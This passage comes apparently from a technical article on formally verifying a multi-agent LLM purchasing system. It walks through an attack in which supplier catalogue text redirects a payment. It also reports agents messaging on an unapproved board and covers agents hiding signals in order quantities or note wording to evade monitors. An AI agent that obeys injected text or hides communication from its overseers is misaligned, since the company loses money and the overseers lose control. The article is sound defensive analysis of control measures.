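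Khan's runtime detects the change only when the buyer tries to write the new balance, which is too late if the buyer has already paid. The buyer should reserve the $1,500 in the record before asking for approval and return it if the manager refuses. This also keeps the memory operation short. Otherwise, it would stay open while the buyer waited for the manager, possibly for hours, and the runtime would abort the purchase if the balance changed in that time.

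Text on a supplier's catalogue page can change which account the buyer pays, even when the manager has approved the item and price and the buyer pays only after approval. The plan passed VeriPlan before the buyer read the page, and no value in shared memory changed. The models in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* show that hostile text can enter an agent's context through MCP, but they don't include this company's payments. If a developer added a payment action and a rule that catalogue text must not choose the account, TLC would find the attack before deployment. Stopping the attack in the running system requires a separate control, such as a payment tool that accepts only accounts registered by the finance department.

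No method catches the wrong item, because no model includes the type of toner the second-floor printer uses. Even a rule that compares the approved order with the payment would pass, since both list the same wrong item. If the requester had supplied a part number, ordinary code could compare it with the order. Without one, a person has to notice that the toner doesn't fit the printer.

TLC can't find the undeclared message either, because its model contains only declared channels. TraceFix's runtime monitor catches the message. AgentThread would treat it as a valid A2A message, since the protocol lets an agent contact any other agent whose address it has.

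This table omits ProbGuard because what it catches depends on the unsafe condition the developer defines. It could warn of payments without approval if the recordings include similar runs. But a program can test for approval at the moment of payment, so a probability adds little here.

### Passing every check separately

Suppose the company fixes the faults that the tools found, and every check now passes. If the running system conforms to all the models, it does have all the properties that the tools checked. This still may not give the company what it wants, which is roughly that every order o satisfies

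paid(o) → approved(o) ∧ price(o) ≤ balance ∧ payee(o) = supplier(o)

where "balance" is the money available just before the payment. The separate results don't imply this formula because they are about different states. In Agentproof's graph, "approved" means that the run visited a certain node. In TraceFix, it means that a message with a certain label arrived. In VeriPlan, it is a fact that becomes true after a step in the plan. None of these identifies which order the manager approved. The balance appears only in Khan's model of memory, and the payee doesn't appear in any of the published models.

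One method may also assume something that another does not guarantee. TraceFix assumes that the buyer follows its prompt, but AgentThread shows that supplier text can reach the buyer, which might then do something else. Khan's runtime assumes that it handles every change to the budget record, but MCP does not prevent a server from offering a tool that changes the record directly.

The safeguards can interfere with one another. Suppose the buyer doesn't reserve the money first, and Khan's runtime aborts the buyer's operation because the balance has changed. The buyer starts again and sends the approver a second request. If TraceFix checked a design in which the approver answers one request per order and then finishes, nobody reads the second request and the buyer waits forever. The runtime correctly prevented a stale write, and the design TraceFix checked had no deadlock, but that design didn't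 include the retry.

### What a combined proof would need

A combined proof would start with a single description of the state that all the parts share. The state would include each order's item, price, payee and approval, the current balance, and which text came from outside the company. A formal model would then describe how each part changes this state, including when it aborts, retries or crashes. Finally, someone would have to prove that the payment tool, the memory runtime and the message monitor follow the model. The LLMs could still choose any available action.

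This model grows quickly with the number of agents. If each agent can be at any of 20 steps, three agents have up to 8,000 combinations of positions and six have up to 64 million, before counting messages or budgets. Dantas and colleagues point out that checking several agents together belongs to a harder class of problems than checking one. Some questions have no general algorithm, such as whether a group of agents can force a certain outcome when the agents remember their own past but can't see each other's state.

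The company can avoid that question by asking instead whether any combination of the agents' choices can lead to an unapproved payment. This is a stricter test, and a model checker can answer it for a finite model. The check may flag collusion that would never happen, but for payments this is a reasonable tradeoff for a definite result.

Another way to limit the size is to verify each part separately and connect the parts with contracts. An assume-guarantee contract states what a part assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. For example, the memory runtime could guarantee that a reservation never exceeds the balance, and the payment tool could assume this when it pays. The argument works if every assumption follows from another part's guarantee or from something the company can check directly.

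Such arguments can easily become circular. If the payment tool behaves correctly because the runtime does, and the runtime behaves correctly because the payment tool does, neither claim has any support. Induction can solve this for safety properties. The proof has to establish that each part keeps its guarantee at the next step as long as all the others have kept theirs so far. If every part also starts correctly, none can be the first to fail.

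*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) applies contracts to the tool calls of a single agent. In one example, the contract assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information and guarantees that the agent gives refunds only within the authorised limit. The verdict is "idle" if the service breaks the assumption, and "fail" if the service meets it but the agent exceeds the limit.

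This distinction helps to find the faulty part, but a contract guarantees nothing when its assumption is false. If the budget record shows the wrong balance, the buyer may overspend without breaking its own contract. The record therefore also needs a contract, with a guarantee that matches the buyer's assumption.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, sketch a chain of this kind for agents that act in the physical world. One layer checks a plan against the user's intentions and policies, a second checks whether current conditions are safe for it, and a third controls the movement. They argue that no single layer can do all this because the necessary facts become available at different times. The purchasing system involves no physical movement, so it may not need exactly these layers, but the point about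 timing applies to it too. Checking the buyer's plan can establish that approval comes before payment, but not what the balance will be when the buyer pays.

The guarantees in this chain are probabilities. If each of three layers works 95 percent of the time when the earlier ones have worked, all three work in

0.95³ ≈ 85.7%

of cases. If we know only that each layer works 95 percent of the time overall, the worst case is that no two ever fail together, which leaves 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85 percent. With seven safeguards, the same calculation leaves only 65 percent. Adding safeguards can therefore weaken the overall guarantee if the system depends on every one of them. Bensalem and colleagues consider the extension to several agents the most important problem still open.

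### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, a proposal by Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (October 2026), combines several of these guarantees for one agent. The agent must attach a proof to every tool call, showing that the call keeps the agreed rules whatever the tool returns. A program called the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, checks the proof and only then makes the call. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold throughout the run, even if the agent is malicious.

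In the main example, a travel agency's agent may commit up to €2,000 in total, including fees, with no limit on individual bookings. It may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and it may send a passport only to the right consulate. Once the agent has committed €900, it can prove that another booking is within the budget if that booking is capped at €1,100, but not if it is capped at €1,101. Later, the agent receives a message with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock rejects the call because that address isn't on the approved list, whether or not the message is identified as an attack.

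For the purchasing system, a contract could require that the manager has approved the exact order and that the payment goes to a registered account. This would stop the buyer from carrying out the plan without approval, taking the shortcut for repeat orders or paying the account named in the supplier's text. The contract could also prevent overspending if the description of the budget tool accounts for other purchases. If the description wrongly treats the budget as the buyer's alone, the company can overspend even though the proof is valid.

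Buying the wrong item would be harder to prevent. Some rules need a judgement, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties can appoint an "expert", for example an LLM with a fixed prompt. The expert's verdict counts as true under the contract, so if it accepts the wrong toner, the buyer can still prove that the buyer kept the contract.

The method covers one agent under one contract, so it doesn't show that the buyer and approver will avoid a circular wait. A contract with a deadline would at least end the wait. The company still has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of the tools. Relying on these is safer than trusting the buyer to follow its prompt, because the company can examine all three before it chooses an agent.

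### Channels that nobody declared

The purchasing example assumes that the company knows every way the agents can communicate. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved board. A model that lists only approved channels omits such a board, so a proof about those channels doesn't cover what the agents might arrange there.

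TraceFix's monitor checks locks and messages but doesn't restrict agents' other tools, so the requester could put its message to the approver in a comment on the order file. If the file were in shared memory, Khan's runtime would record the comment as an ordinary write. Otherwise, neither system would detect it.

A company can reduce this risk by running agents in a sandbox where approved tools are their only connection to the outside world, as the Airlock does. But agents can still hide messages in how they use those tools. For example, a buyer agent can pass information to another agent through the number of items it orders or the wording of a note.

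For payments, the safer assumption is that the agents can tell each other anything. The payment tool should check the manager's approval itself and ignore what the approver agent says about it. A secret message claiming that an order is cleared then has no effect on the payment. Coordination can still fail, because a message that the model doesn't include can make an agent finish early and leave the others waiting.

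### How far the evidence goes

None of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues applies model checking to agent tasks of realistic length, such as software repairs that take hundreds of actions. The survey rates the evidence for nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medical research. Each claim starts at High and drops a level for each type of weakness, such as a single supporting study or a narrow test setting. Seven claims end at Very Low, which means larger studies would probably find substantially different figures.

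The other two claims, both rated Moderate, are that none of 16 LLM agents scored above 60 percent on a broad safety benchmark and that LLMs write LTL formulas with correct syntax more than 90 percent of the time. Neither shows that formal verification makes a deployed agent safer. Both would drop to Low on the stricter GRADE scale, which normally starts observational studies at that level.

These ratings apply to measured results, not to proofs. A search of every path in a finite graph is exhaustive however many studies have tried it. It is still uncertain how often such a search finds serious faults in real systems and how much harm it prevents.

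One reviewer selected the survey's 38 studies in May 2026, and a later check found 11 relevant papers missing, including those on AgentGuard and SpecMAS. The survey also omits TraceFix, AgentThread and Khan's work. Adding them would probably not raise the ratings much, since the evidence for each comes mainly from its own developers' tests.

TraceFix complicates the judgement about scale, because its average monitored run has about twice as many actions as the longest plans that existing systems can verify, according to the survey. It can handle these tasks because it models only the locks and messages.

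### Checking only the dangerous steps

Dantas and colleagues consider this kind of partial verification promising for long tasks. A purchase might take 300 actions, but only the payment moves money. To enforce approval, the payment tool needs only a record of which orders the manager approved and what they contained. The other 299 actions can happen in any order without making this check harder. A small check is also easier to review, and the company can change the payment rule without verifying the locks again.

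This works best when one tool controls every instance of the dangerous action. If the buyer also has a company credit card, the check on bank payments no longer ensures that the manager approves all spending.

It is also hard to know in advance which steps are dangerous. A catalogue page can determine where the money goes, even though reading it looks harmless. When the company buys the wrong item, the only step that goes wrong is choosing the toner, which looks routine. A check limited to the payment can keep money from going to the wrong account if it compares the account with a trusted list, but it has no similar list of what people meant to order.

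Dantas and colleagues note that nobody has yet shown that partial verification works at scale. Researchers would need to show that the unchecked steps can't undermine the checked ones. For the purchasing system, this means proving that no other tool can spend money or alter the manager's approval. That is a much smaller task than verifying all 300 actions, and a company could start with the tools that have access to its bank account.
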